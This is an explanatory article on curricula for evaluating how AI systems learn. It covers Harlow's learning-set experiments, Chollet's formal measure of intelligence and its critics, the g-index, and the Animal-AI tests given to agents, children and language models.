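# Curricula in AI Evaluation: Testing How Systems Acquire Skills They Do Not Already Have

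## What is a curriculum in AI evaluation, and why test learning instead of skill?

An evaluation curriculum is a sequence of tasks that researchers give an AI system to find out how well it learns. The system can use what it learned in one task on the next, and researchers measure how its performance changes along the way. In most AI tests, researchers instead ask unconnected questions and report the number of correct answers as a measure of what the system can do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar video games with successive levels, is a prominent current example of a curriculum. The method is much older than AI benchmarks, and its classic demonstration comes from animal psychology.

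In 1949 Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, published experiments in which rhesus monkeys worked through 344 short problems. Each problem used a new pair of objects, and food was always under the same one, while the objects switched between left and right. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that on the second trial of each problem, the monkeys chose correctly 52% of the time in the first 8 problems, about chance, and over 90% of the time in the last 112. *Going back to “basics”* (Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the task for wolves and dogs, puts the final level at almost 100%, probably because it describes the very end of the series and not an average over the last third.

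The second trial matters because a monkey can only guess on the first. Whether right or wrong, the guess reveals where the food is, so a monkey that makes full use of it can choose correctly on every later trial of that problem. Harlow's student Marvin Levine later called this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" (Thomas, 2019, *Learning to learn*). Over the series, the monkeys went from learning almost nothing from the first trial to learning nearly everything they could from it.

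Medin ruled out two simple explanations for the monkeys' improvement. They couldn't have relied on a single feature to find the food, because an attribute that went with reward in one problem could go with no reward in the next. They also weren't just getting used to the procedure, because monkeys in such experiments usually practice pushing objects aside for food before the problems begin. Harlow's curve shows that learning got faster, but it doesn't settle what the monkeys learned. *Structure learning in action* describes it as an abstract rule that one object is rewarded and the other isn't. Medin argued that no such abstraction was necessary, and that monkeys would improve in the same way if they generalized the feedback that comes with an expected reward from one problem to the next.

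Using new objects in every problem was important to this design. If Harlow had reused objects, his scores would have mixed memory for particular objects with the ability to learn about new ones. He doubted that his monkeys would do much better than chance if he brought old problems back, but later studies in Medin's review suggest that he underestimated them. Four monkeys with extensive training on 72 pairs of objects still chose correctly about 90% of the time after gaps of 30 to 210 days.

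A 1968 experiment by Riopelle and Moon, also in Medin's review, separated skill from learning. Some stumptail monkeys got seven repeated problems a day, with the same correct objects each time, and three new ones. They soon made perfect first choices on the repeats. Other monkeys got ten new problems a day. When both groups then faced 50 problems with only new objects, the second group did significantly better. The groups were small, and the first had met fewer new problems, but perfect scores on familiar problems were still a poor guide to how well a monkey would learn an unfamiliar one.

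### How developers can buy skill

*Skill* is how well a system performs a given task at a given time, such as a monkey's success rate on trial 2 of problem 300. *Prior knowledge* is everything relevant to the task that the system contains before the test, whether its makers built it in or it learned it in training. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives during the test. In one of Harlow's problems, this is a single bit, which of two objects hides the food, and trial 1 provides all of it. *Skill acquisition* is the gain in skill, and a system acquires skill efficiently if it gains a lot relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

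François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, contributed most to the case for testing how AI systems acquire skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like without making it any better at handling new problems. One way is to supply prior knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 because engineers had written a method for playing chess into it. Neither the program nor what they learned from building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

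The other way is to supply data, which Chollet illustrates with a deliberately stupid learner. It is a hashtable, a lookup table that files each item under a key, with a rule that matches any new situation to the most similar stored one. Suppose we record a vast number of situations from a video game and store a good move with each. Given a new screen, the table finds the nearest stored screen and makes the move stored with it. It generalizes only as far as its fixed measure of similarity allows, and adding entries leaves fewer gaps between stored situations without extending that reach. With unlimited data, no gaps that matter remain, and the table "solves" any game for which somebody can generate the recordings.

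Chollet thought that real systems of the time were closer to this table than their publicity suggested. OpenAI trained Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2, on 45,000 years of play. Five beat top human players in a restricted version of the game with 16 characters instead of over 100. After OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it within days.

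Chollet argues that we see skill as a sign of intelligence because, among people, the inference is sound. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. We can't assume that a machine acquired its skill this way, because the intelligence behind a chess program may have been that of its programmers.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the test differs from the practice. He also states this definition mathematically. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the current overview of the benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's paper, repeats his argument that enough prior knowledge or training data can produce skill without showing how well a system learns. It defines artificial general intelligence as a system that learns as efficiently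 as humans.

Not everyone needs to test learning. A company that wants its invoices processed needs a system that processes them well, and has little reason to ask whether the skill came from efficient learning or from a huge number of examples. Chollet agrees that when the task is the end goal, performance on the task is the right thing to measure. ARC Prize, however, rejects the popular definition of general intelligence as the ability to automate most economically valuable work. People who measure skill and people who measure learning are partly asking different questions, and learning ability matters most when nobody can list the tasks in advance.

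In 2019, Chollet also argued that the deep-learning models of the time generalized only locally, much like the hashtable, though he allowed that their successors might do better. The point about measurement doesn't depend on that judgment. A high score can come from a lookup table or a fast learner, and a tester can't tell which from the score alone.

### What the word "curriculum" refers to

Writers on evaluation use "curriculum" for at least three things, and it is easy to slide between them.

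Most commonly, a curriculum is a designed sequence of tasks, fixed before any learner starts. Harlow's 344 problems, in their order, are a curriculum in this sense, and so are the levels of a game. "Evaluation curriculum" has this meaning when used without a qualifier.

In formal work, "curriculum" can also mean the record of one learner's interactions with a task. Chollet models learning as a loop in which the task presents a situation, the system responds and receives feedback, and both the system and the task update. The response can change the state of the task, and therefore the situation the system faces next. Two players who start the same game but turn different ways at the first door will soon have different records.

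Finally, a curriculum can be the set of practice tasks a learner gets before a separate test. Riopelle and Moon's daily problems were the practice, and the 50 all-new problems were the test.

The meaning given to "curriculum" affects whether two systems count as having been treated equally. Suppose both complete the same ten levels, one in 200 moves and the other in 5,000. They went through the same designed sequence, but their records are very different, and the slower system had far more opportunity to gather information. The meaning also affects which scores count. A tester may score every task in a designed sequence, but if the curriculum is only practice, the score that matters comes from the test that follows.

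A *training curriculum* is something else again. Machine-learning developers often arrange training material in a helpful order, typically from easy to hard, so that a model learns faster or ends up better. They call this curriculum learning. It is a way of building a model and measures nothing by itself. The same hundred puzzles, sorted by difficulty, could serve either purpose. If a developer trains a model on them and keeps only the improved model, they are a training curriculum. If a tester takes a finished system through them and records how its performance changes, they are an evaluation curriculum. The first use tends to spoil the second, because a model that has trained on the puzzles may simply know them. (Chollet's own vocabulary can mislead here. He writes "training curriculum" for the situations a system meets in the learning phase of his model, but that phase is part of a measurement,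 so it belongs on the evaluation side.)

### Why a learning curve needs a control for prior knowledge

Looking for a rise in scores over the sequence does not necessarily solve the problem of skill acquired before the test. For example, two imaginary systems might attempt six related tasks of equal difficulty, each scored out of 100.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Average | Gain, first to last |
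|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| System B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 63 | 70 |

A test that consisted of task 6 alone would rate the systems equal. Over all six tasks, A has the higher average and B the larger gain, and only B has visibly learned anything. But A's scores may be flat because its developers had already trained it on these tasks or close relatives, in which case it learned nothing during the test. Or the tasks may have been new to A, and it worked out how to do them in the first moments of task 1 and used that from then on, in which case it learned much faster than B. The six scores would be the same either way, and a measure based on gain would give A zero.

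Part of the trouble is that six scores show only one of two curves. One curve shows how fast a learner improves within a single task, and the other shows how that rate changes from one task to the next. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson distinguished the two in a 1942 commentary, whose hypothetical graphs, as Thomas points out, anticipated Harlow's. If A worked out task 1 on the spot, its first few moves there should look like fumbling, which they shouldn't if it already knew the task.

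Harlow's problems include such a check, because nobody can beat 50% on trial 1 without information from outside the problem. In 1963, Cross, Fletcher and Harlow let monkeys live with certain objects in their home cages, then made those objects always correct for one group and always incorrect for another. Both groups beat chance on trial 1 of problems that included a home-cage object, according to Medin's review. Monkeys whose cage objects were arbitrarily correct or incorrect did no better than a control group. Few AI tasks allow such a clean check, because a first move in a game is seldom a pure guess.

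Even this check catches only some kinds of prior knowledge. A visitor who first met Harlow's monkeys at problem 233 would see them score 50% on trial 1, as they should, and then over 90% on trial 2, problem after problem, just like System A. The monkeys had already practiced on 232 problems, but the visitor might conclude that they learn instantly by nature. They didn't know the answers to the new problems, but they knew how problems of this kind work, which is also prior knowledge in a test meant for newcomers.

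B's rising line has this difficulty too, because a slow start can reflect something other than slow learning. Psychologists discovered this when they used learning sets to rank species. In J. M. Warren's 1965 comparison, a rhesus monkey reached 85% on trial 2 after 400 problems, while a rat reached 60% after 1,800, as Thomas reports. By 1974 Warren had given up on the method, because primates see so much better than most mammals that nobody could tell how much of the gap was due to eyesight. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) reports that rats improved far faster, and rivaled the monkeys, when experimenters gave them smells to tell apart instead of objects. The comparison is loose, and an early smell study by Slotnick and Katz gave no trial-2 percentages, as Thomas notes. But in a 1998 experiment by Thomas and Bailey, three rats choosing among scented ping-pong balls averaged 87%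 on trial 2 of problems 16 to 30.

Good eyesight changes a learning curve just as prior knowledge does, and upbringing can too. Rivas-Blanco and colleagues describe an early study in which dogs beat wolves at relearning a choice after the experimenter switched the reward. The wolves had had limited contact with people and may have been uneasy in the test. In a later replication, hand-reared wolves outperformed the dogs.

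Chollet proposes comparing systems that start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks they could not have known in advance, to see which ends up with more skill. If A and B met those conditions, A would be the better learner by a wide margin, even though its line is flat. But if A's developers had trained it on the six tasks, its row of 90s would be no evidence of how it learns.

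## How can learning from a curriculum be defined mathematically?

Chollet's 2019 paper turns each part of his definition of intelligence into a formula and combines the formulas into a single number. Nobody can calculate that number exactly, but the formulas make the definition precise and have consequences that are easy to miss in the verbal version.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

In Chollet's model, an intelligent system interacts with a task. The task has a current state and three functions. The first generates situations from the state, such as the next screen of a game. The second scores the system's response and returns feedback, and the third updates the state based on the response. Scores and feedback are separate because the feedback a learner receives can be partial, late or missing.

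The intelligent system also has a state, which holds everything it knows. From this state it generates a *skill program*, which takes in situations from the task and outputs responses. The system updates its state after each round of feedback. Chollet's example is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games. The algorithm is the intelligent system, and the trained network that plays a particular game is a skill program. Chollet's model attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

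During the *training phase*, the two parties repeat a loop:

1. The task generates a situation.
2. The system generates a skill program, without having seen that situation.
3. The skill program responds to the situation.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback.
5. The system and the task both update their states.

When training ends, the system generates a final skill program. In the *evaluation phase*, this program responds to a new series of situations from the same task, and the system can no longer revise it. The program may have a working memory and adapt to the situations, but only in ways the system already wrote into it.

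One of Harlow's problems fits this model if trial 1 is the training phase and the later trials are the evaluation. In trial 1, the monkey lifts the blue cup, finds nothing, and forms the skill program "lift the red box". The later trials test how well that program works. ARC-AGI-3 does not fit the model, because ARC Prize scores systems on the same levels they are learning from.

### Sufficient and optimal curricula

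In Chollet's formulas, a *curriculum* is the record of the situations, responses and feedback in one learner's training phase on a task. He wants the definition to cover both teaching and a learner's own exploration.

The logician and computer scientist Yuri Gurevich uses the word more loosely in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), describing a curriculum in Chollet's approach as a carefully crafted sequence of tasks. That is closer to how benchmark designers think, but in Chollet's formulas a curriculum belongs to a single task.

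A *sufficient curriculum* leads the system to a skill program that reaches a chosen skill threshold in the evaluation. An *optimal curriculum* leads it to the best skill program it can produce for the task. Both depend on the system as well as the task. A thousand chess positions with the best move marked might be sufficient for a system that learns by imitation but useless for one that learns only from winning and losing.

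A curriculum is optimal here if it brings a system to the best performance it is capable of, however much experience that takes. If a curriculum of a million chess games and one of ten both bring a system to its best possible play, both are optimal. They differ in the amount of experience, which a separate formula measures.

### Measuring knowledge by the length of programs

To compare prior knowledge with experience, Chollet measures both in a unit from algorithmic information theory. This theory measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. That length is the string's *algorithmic complexity*, or Kolmogorov complexity. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because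 it contains no pattern that would make a much shorter program possible.

Chollet writes H(s) for the complexity of a string s, and H(s₁ | s₂) for *relative* complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces s₁ when given s₂ as input. If s₁ is a chess program and s₂ is a program for chess with a different castling rule, H(s₁ | s₂) is small because a short edit turns s₂ into s₁. If s₂ is a cake recipe, it doesn't help produce s₁, so H(s₁ | s₂) is about as large as H(s₁).

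Skill programs are also strings, so the same tool can measure how much of a solution is still missing, given what is already there. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold in the evaluation. Each of Chollet's quantities is an amount of information about Sol, divided by H(Sol).

### Generalization difficulty

*Generalization difficulty* is about the gap between practice and test. Let TrainSol be the shortest program that performs optimally on the situations in the curriculum. Then:

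GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

If Sol takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch and 400 bits when TrainSol is available, the difficulty is 0.4. If TrainSol already passes the evaluation, the difficulty is 0, and if it doesn't help, the difficulty is 1.

Chollet's wording doesn't match this formula. He describes generalization difficulty as the fraction of the solution that the training solution "explains", which would be 0.6 in this example, but the formula gives the fraction that remains unexplained. The rest of his discussion agrees with the formula, since he says a task has zero difficulty when the shortest training solution is good enough for the test. The wording seems to be a slip, and the formula is the version to follow.

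The simplest program that fits the training data can fail the test, even though scientists usually expect simple rules to generalize well. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if the number is above zero". The next point, −0.1, turns out to be "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The short rule discarded the points' exact positions, which weren't needed in training but would have helped on the test. If −0.1 had been "false", the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong, so the example doesn't show that storing more is generally better.

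The intelligence formula uses a *developer-aware* version of this quantity, which also takes account of the system's state before training, here called Initial:

Developer-aware GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, Initial) / H(Sol)

If developers build the answer into the system, it doesn't have to generalize, even if the test differs greatly from the practice. Such a task would still count as difficult under the basic formula, but the developer-aware formula gives a value near zero.

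### Priors and experience

The formula for *priors* measures how much of the solution the system contained at the start:

P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | Initial)) / H(Sol)

A system that already contains the whole solution has priors of 1, and a system that contains nothing relevant has priors of 0. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system with an encyclopedia in its memory isn't penalized for it on a task where the encyclopedia doesn't help.

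*Experience* accumulates step by step. At step t, the system is in state Sₜ and receives data Dₜ, which consists of the situation, its own response and the feedback:

Experience at step t = H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, Dₜ)

E = the sum of these amounts over all steps / H(Sol)

The experience at each step is the number of bits that the new data would save a perfect learner in writing the solution, though the actual system may save fewer. Repeated feedback therefore adds to a slow learner's total experience. Suppose a piece of feedback holds 50 relevant bits. A system that absorbs them the first time gains no more experience from later showings. A system that absorbs nothing until the tenth showing receives 50 bits each time, for a total of 500 bits of experience from 50 bits of information. In *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, which adapts Chollet's formulas to agents that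 face unexpected changes, Alspector (2021) notes that neural networks trained in the usual way may need several showings.

### The formula for intelligence

For one task and one curriculum, Chollet divides the developer-aware difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. The full formula averages this ratio over curricula and tasks:

Intelligence = average over tasks of ( ω × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) )

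Here θ is the skill threshold for the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on it. The sum runs over all sufficient curricula, and p is the probability that the system gets a particular one. The claim covers the tasks included in the average. Chollet gives high value to tasks that matter to people, a choice that some researchers dispute. A second version replaces the threshold with the best skill the system can reach and sums over optimal curricula.

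A single-task example shows how the ratio behaves. Suppose ω, θ and p are all 1, and two systems both reach the threshold. The inputs below are hypothetical.

| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Specialist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 |

The formula gives the newcomer a score six times as high as the specialist's, even though the specialist needed only a quarter as much experience. Counting practice alone would make the specialist look like the faster learner, but it started with most of the solution, and its knowledge and the practice left it little to work out.

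Prior knowledge counts against the specialist twice, because it increases the denominator and limits the numerator. The initial state and the training solution together can't leave more of the solution unexplained than the initial state does alone, so developer-aware difficulty is at most 1 − P, which is 0.2 for the specialist. Even if the specialist had needed almost no experience, its score could not have exceeded 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

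Chollet intends preparation to lower a system's score. But a heavily prepared system, such as the imaginary System A if its developers had trained it on the six tasks, gets a low score however well it learns, so the score isn't evidence of slow learning. An evaluator who wants to know how well such a system learns needs tasks for which it has few priors.

The scores aren't percentages either. With priors of 0.1, experience of 0.2 and a difficulty of 0.6, the ratio is 2.

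### Can anyone calculate it?

No algorithm can compute the algorithmic complexity of every string, but an algorithm can approximate it from above. As *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) explains, a computer can run all possible programs in parallel and keep track of the shortest one so far that outputs the string. But nobody knows in general how far the length of that program is from the true minimum. This is a problem for Chollet's formulas, which consist of ratios and differences. If the estimates for the numerator and denominator are both too high by unknown amounts, the ratio can be too high or too low.

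Gurevich shows that no computable function can even approximate complexity to within a fixed error. If a computable function always stayed within, say, 1,000 bits of the true value, subtracting 1,000 from its output would give a guaranteed minimum for every string's complexity. A short program could then search for a string with a guaranteed minimum of a million bits and print it. That program would be a description of the string shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the minimum.

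The choice of programming language is also a problem. Complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, and theorists usually ignore it. Gurevich points out that a ratio can be very sensitive to such a constant. If the numerator of the difficulty formula is 1 bit and the denominator is 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every complexity a million bits larger, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1.

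The obvious response is to choose one sensible language and use it throughout, and Gurevich accepts this in principle. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends "natural" reference machines, meaning ones without extreme biases. Which machines count as natural has to be judged by intuition, because any string, however complex, has complexity 1 on some universal machine. A natural machine would probably avoid Gurevich's million extra bits, but smaller constants would remain, and they would matter most for tasks with very short solutions, like "lift the red box".

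Legg and Hutter's earlier definition shares these problems with Chollet's. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. They concede that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, and that their definition can't be used directly as a test.

Chollet replies that the framework's main value is a change of perspective. Researchers can use it to decide what to control for, and they could use a computable approximation of the formula as a target when they build systems. He also admits that his first benchmark, ARC, doesn't quantify the generalization difficulty of its tasks, and suggests estimating it from how well people do on them. Gurevich finds the formalization unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. But he doesn't think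 Chollet's approach really depends on the formalization, which he sees as useful for motivation and inspiration.

ARC Prize's current work uses the ideas in roughly this way. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, scores efficiency by counting moves instead of bits. The developers did use program length during design, to check that games were different enough. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test is lenient because, when the separate solutions are equally long, it rejects a pair only if the combined program is no longer than either solution, which means the second game adds practically nothing to the first.

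### Which curricula, and what counts as one task?

Even if every complexity were known exactly, the result would depend on which curricula the system is likely to get. Suppose a system's ratio is 0.8 after a well-chosen set of examples and 0.2 after a long and repetitive one, and both bring it up to the threshold. If it gets the good examples 90% of the time, the average is 0.74. If the same system gets them 10% of the time, the average is 0.26. Curricula that leave it below the threshold contribute nothing, so bad teaching can lower the score further.

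Chollet accepts this dependence and concludes that developing better curricula is a worthwhile subject for research, because they bring out more skill and more intelligence. This makes sense for someone who wants to build a capable system, but it complicates comparisons between systems, because the formula measures each system together with its likely teachers. A comparison is fair only if the evaluator gives both systems the same opportunities, and even then the teaching may happen to suit one of them better.

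In the basic formula, the system also starts every task from the same initial state, so nothing it learned in one task carries over to the next. That would eliminate the effect Harlow discovered, because a monkey that forgot everything between problems would do no better on the second trial of problem 344 than on the second trial of problem 1.

Chollet's definitions allow two ways around this. The first is to let the monkey keep its memory and count whatever it knows at the start of problem 300 as its initial state. But then "win-stay, lose-shift" is part of its priors, so having learned to learn lowers its score on that problem. The second is to treat the whole series as one task. The first few hundred problems are the curriculum, the rest are the evaluation, and "win-stay, lose-shift" is the skill program, with a working memory for the result of the last trial. This gives the monkey credit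 for what it learned across problems.

Treating the series as one task seems better for an evaluation curriculum, but it requires deciding where a task begins and ends. In a video game, the task could be a single level, the whole game, or all games of that type. Knowledge from level 1 is prior knowledge if the task is level 2, and experience if the task is the whole game. This choice may make little difference to the total P + E, but it can greatly change the generalization difficulty, because the formula compares the solution with what was enough during practice, and the choice of task changes what counts as practice.

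### Computable substitutes

Several researchers have replaced parts of Chollet's formula with quantities they can calculate. Alspector proposes counting the edits between compressed versions of an agent's knowledge from before and after it adapts. His examples are notional, and he leaves the experiments to future work.

*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of generalization difficulty by estimating what share of all the candidate rules that fit the training data also do well on the test. If the share is 1 in 1,024, a learner needs 10 bits of guidance beyond the data. By this measure, recognizing handwritten digits is easier than recognizing objects in small photographs, and recognizing objects in the large and varied ImageNet collection is harder still. Learning new categories of simple images from a few examples can be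 harder than classifying complex images. The researchers aimed to capture general trends and don't present their estimates as precise.

Another option is to construct tasks of known difficulty. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) does this by combining rules and choosing which ones to withhold from training.

### The g-index

The most complete attempt at a computable version came from the company Maya Labs. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) introduces the generalization index, or g-index. Its "curriculum" is a set of training tasks, each with an English description and a reference program that solves it. A typical task is to search Google for a phrase and save the results to a file. After training on the curriculum, a system has to write programs for tasks it hasn't seen.

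All programs are diagrams of boxes and wires. Each box does one job, such as running a search, and the wires carry data between boxes. This makes two programs easy to compare. An algorithm finds the largest part of the wiring that they have in common, and gives each matched pair of boxes a value between 0 and 1 for how many of their settings agree. It then calculates the divergence between the programs:

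Divergence = 1 − (sum of the matches)² / (boxes in one program × boxes in the other)

If both programs have four boxes and three match perfectly, the divergence is 1 − 9/16, or 0.44. The system's *performance* on a task is 1 minus the divergence between its program and the reference, so here it is 0.56. Divergence also replaces relative algorithmic complexity, so the *distance* of a new task from the curriculum is the divergence between its reference program and the most similar program in the training set.

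The score for each test task is then:

√( e^(12 × performance) × Σ W × GD / (ρ + E) )

The g-index is the average of these scores. Chollet's ratio is still recognizable inside the square root:

- GD, the generalization difficulty, is e^(10 × distance).
- E, the experience, is the base-2 logarithm of the computing power used in training times the training time.
- ρ stands for priors.
- W is a weight that falls as the number of training examples in a domain rises.

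The sum runs over the domains in the curriculum, which are groups of similar tasks.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and the open model GPT-Neo after further training on 640 to 10,240 examples from 16 domains. The smallest model, with 345 million parameters, got the highest g-index, 7,903, with an average performance of 0.697. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters had the best average performance, 0.708, but it used twice as many examples and 46 times as much computation. Its g-index was 6,390. The index therefore ranked a model that needed less data and computation above a slightly more skilled one, as its designers wanted. None of the models could write a fully correct program beyond a certain length.

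The tests involved very little generalization. The average distance between test tasks and training data was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers classify anything up to about 0.15 as the lowest level of generalization, where only the settings of a familiar program change. They place tasks that combine two known programs at 0.4 to 0.7, and tasks in unknown domains above 0.85.

The formula also does less to discourage brute force than its designers suggest. The score is a steep exponential function of performance but depends on computation only through a logarithm. With everything else equal, training the smallest model with 46 times as much computation would lower its score on a task by about 13%. A performance improvement of 0.024 would offset this.

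The sum over domains is a more serious problem. The formula calculates a test task's difficulty separately for each domain in the curriculum, including unrelated ones. A domain at a distance of 0.9 contributes a difficulty of about 8,100, while the test task's own domain, at 0.09, contributes about 2.5. With the top model's training figures, a flawless program would get only about 60 points if its own domain were the only one in the sum. The published scores in the thousands must therefore come almost entirely from the unrelated domains. Under the formula as written, a system earns credit for difficult generalization when it handles tasks much like those it trained on, as long as its training also included irrelevant domains.

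The g-index gives up some of Chollet's distinctions to become computable. It measures experience by the amount of computation instead of the amount of relevant information, so a system that trains for a long time on useless data counts as having a lot of experience. Because the scoring never runs a program, a correct solution that differs from the reference loses points. The designers limited this risk by restricting the available boxes, but they expect the risk to grow with larger programs. They chose the constants, such as the 10 and the 12, from trends in their experiments.

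The largest omission is prior knowledge. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues set ρ to a negligible constant for all the models, although each had already learned from a large amount of text. They acknowledge that it's unclear how to compare such a model fairly with one trained from scratch, and suggest estimating the weight of a prior by calculating the index with and without it. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) instead measures each model's improvement over its own starting score per dollar of learning cost. On new board games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000, while Claude Fable 5, which reached the highest level of play, gained 57.

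## How are task sequences built to cover many different skills?

Chollet's formula averages a system's results over tasks but leaves the choice of tasks to the evaluator. Some designers start from a list of abilities and write tests for each. Others build a chain in which each task uses what the system learned in the previous one, or map which skills depend on which.

### A list of abilities: Animal-AI

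Comparative psychologists, who study the abilities of different species, have devised many small tests that an animal should pass only if it has a particular ability. In the cylinder test, the experimenter puts food in a transparent tube with its open ends facing the sides. To get the food, the animal has to resist the urge to head straight for it and instead walk around to an opening.

Animal-AI is a virtual laboratory for giving AI systems tests of this kind. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a small walled arena with ramps, tunnels, boxes and colored balls that stand for food. The AI sees the arena through a single camera and controls a sphere that can only move forward or backward and turn. Green food ends the test, yellow food adds points without ending it, and red balls and red zones on the floor end it with a loss.

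*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes a full set of 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions, for a total of 900 tests. The tests fall into 12 categories, nine of which come directly from animal experiments. An agent usually passes a test if it collects as much food as possible within the time limit. The last two columns of the table give the percentage of tests passed by a simple hand-written program and by the best competition entry in each category.

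| Category | What the agent has to do | Tests | Simple program | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Get food and deal with each kind of object on its own | 162 | 56.7 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible options | 69 | 72.5 | 88.4 |
| Detours | Move away from food to get around a barrier | 45 | 0.0 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | Remember which arms it has already searched | 54 | 7.4 | 51.9 |
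| Spatial elimination | Rule out places where the food can't be | 27 | 0.0 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | Pass up food now for more later | 30 | 32.1 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | Predict where falling food will end up | 27 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | Look for food that has moved out of sight | 90 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 90 | 41.1 | 50.0 |
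| Tool use | Use objects to reach food | 126 | 0.8 | 9.5 |
| Weak generalization | Handle earlier tests with new colors or surprises | 90 | 26.7 | 54.4 |
| Internal models | Handle earlier tests while the lights go off | 90 | 28.9 | 57.8 |

The 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition ran for four months and drew 60 teams. Entrants had the whole arena and could practice on any arrangement of objects, but the organizers kept the tests secret. According to *Animal olympics results*, from the Prague AI company GoodAI, entrants saw only the names of the categories, brief descriptions, and their agents' scores in each category.

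Entrants therefore had to invent their own training curricula. Denys Makoviichuk, who won, built practice arenas by hand, watched how his agent behaved in them, and adjusted the training. For example, he gave the agent a small reward for moving upward, which made it seek out ramps.

Agents with the same learning algorithm performed differently depending on what they practiced on. Beyret and colleagues trained one agent on small square mazes and another on arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. The maze-trained agent solved 99% of new mazes of the same type but only 41% of circular ones, while the other agent solved 64% and 39%, respectively. Beyret and colleagues point out that a competition like this compares combinations of algorithm and practice, so it can't show which of the two is responsible for a good result.

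The entries were good at getting food in the open and choosing between visible options. They were much worse at taking detours and finding hidden food, and the best entry on tool use passed 12 of 126 tests.

A category's name describes what its designers wanted to test, but an agent can pass many of the tests without that ability. The simple program in the table adds up the colored pixels on the left and right of its view and turns toward food and away from danger. It can't count, but it passed 41% of the numerosity tests, slightly more than the average for the entries that beat it overall. It presumably passed them because more food often fills more of the picture.

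Breaking scores down by category can also expose failures that have little to do with the ability being tested. The entries that beat the simple program overall averaged 30.6% on support and gravity, well below the program's 40.7%. Crosby and colleagues observed that many of the agents failed to recognize food in the upper half of their view, probably because they had practiced mainly with food on the ground.

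### Children and language models on the same tasks

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 competition agents on 40 of the tasks, which the children played as an online game. The researchers took four tasks from each of ten levels, an alternative grouping of the tests by ability and rough difficulty. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did about equally well on the first two levels, which involve getting food and choosing between rewards, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. At least six children solved each task, although both groups did poorly on tool use.

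The conditions weren't quite equal. Children had twice as long for each task, to allow for their reaction times. They also watched a two-minute video and played tutorial rounds. Differences between age groups were small, but children who often played joystick-controlled video games tended to perform differently from the rest. The game therefore probably measured, in part, how familiar children were with games.

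The same study shows that similar total scores can hide large differences in performance on particular tasks. The top two agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, earned 49.0% and 48.8% of the points, which put both at the 22nd percentile of the children. But on the first level, ironbar was at the 97th percentile and Trrrrr at the 46th. On object permanence, ironbar was at the 25th percentile and Trrrrr at the very bottom.

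Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, later gave the 40 tasks to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models controlled the sphere with written commands to go a certain distance or turn by a certain angle. They solved some tasks on the first two levels and few on the others. The children did clearly better overall, and the models never outperformed the ten best competition agents. Showing the models a worked example of a level made no notable difference on the three easiest levels.

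These models date from mid-2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The controls also put the models at a disadvantage. A model got one picture after each set of commands, so if it turned halfway around, it could miss food to its side. It could also send at most 30 sets of commands per task, while children could steer continuously. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that steering may have been harder than the reasoning on some tasks.

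### A chain of prerequisites: CommAI

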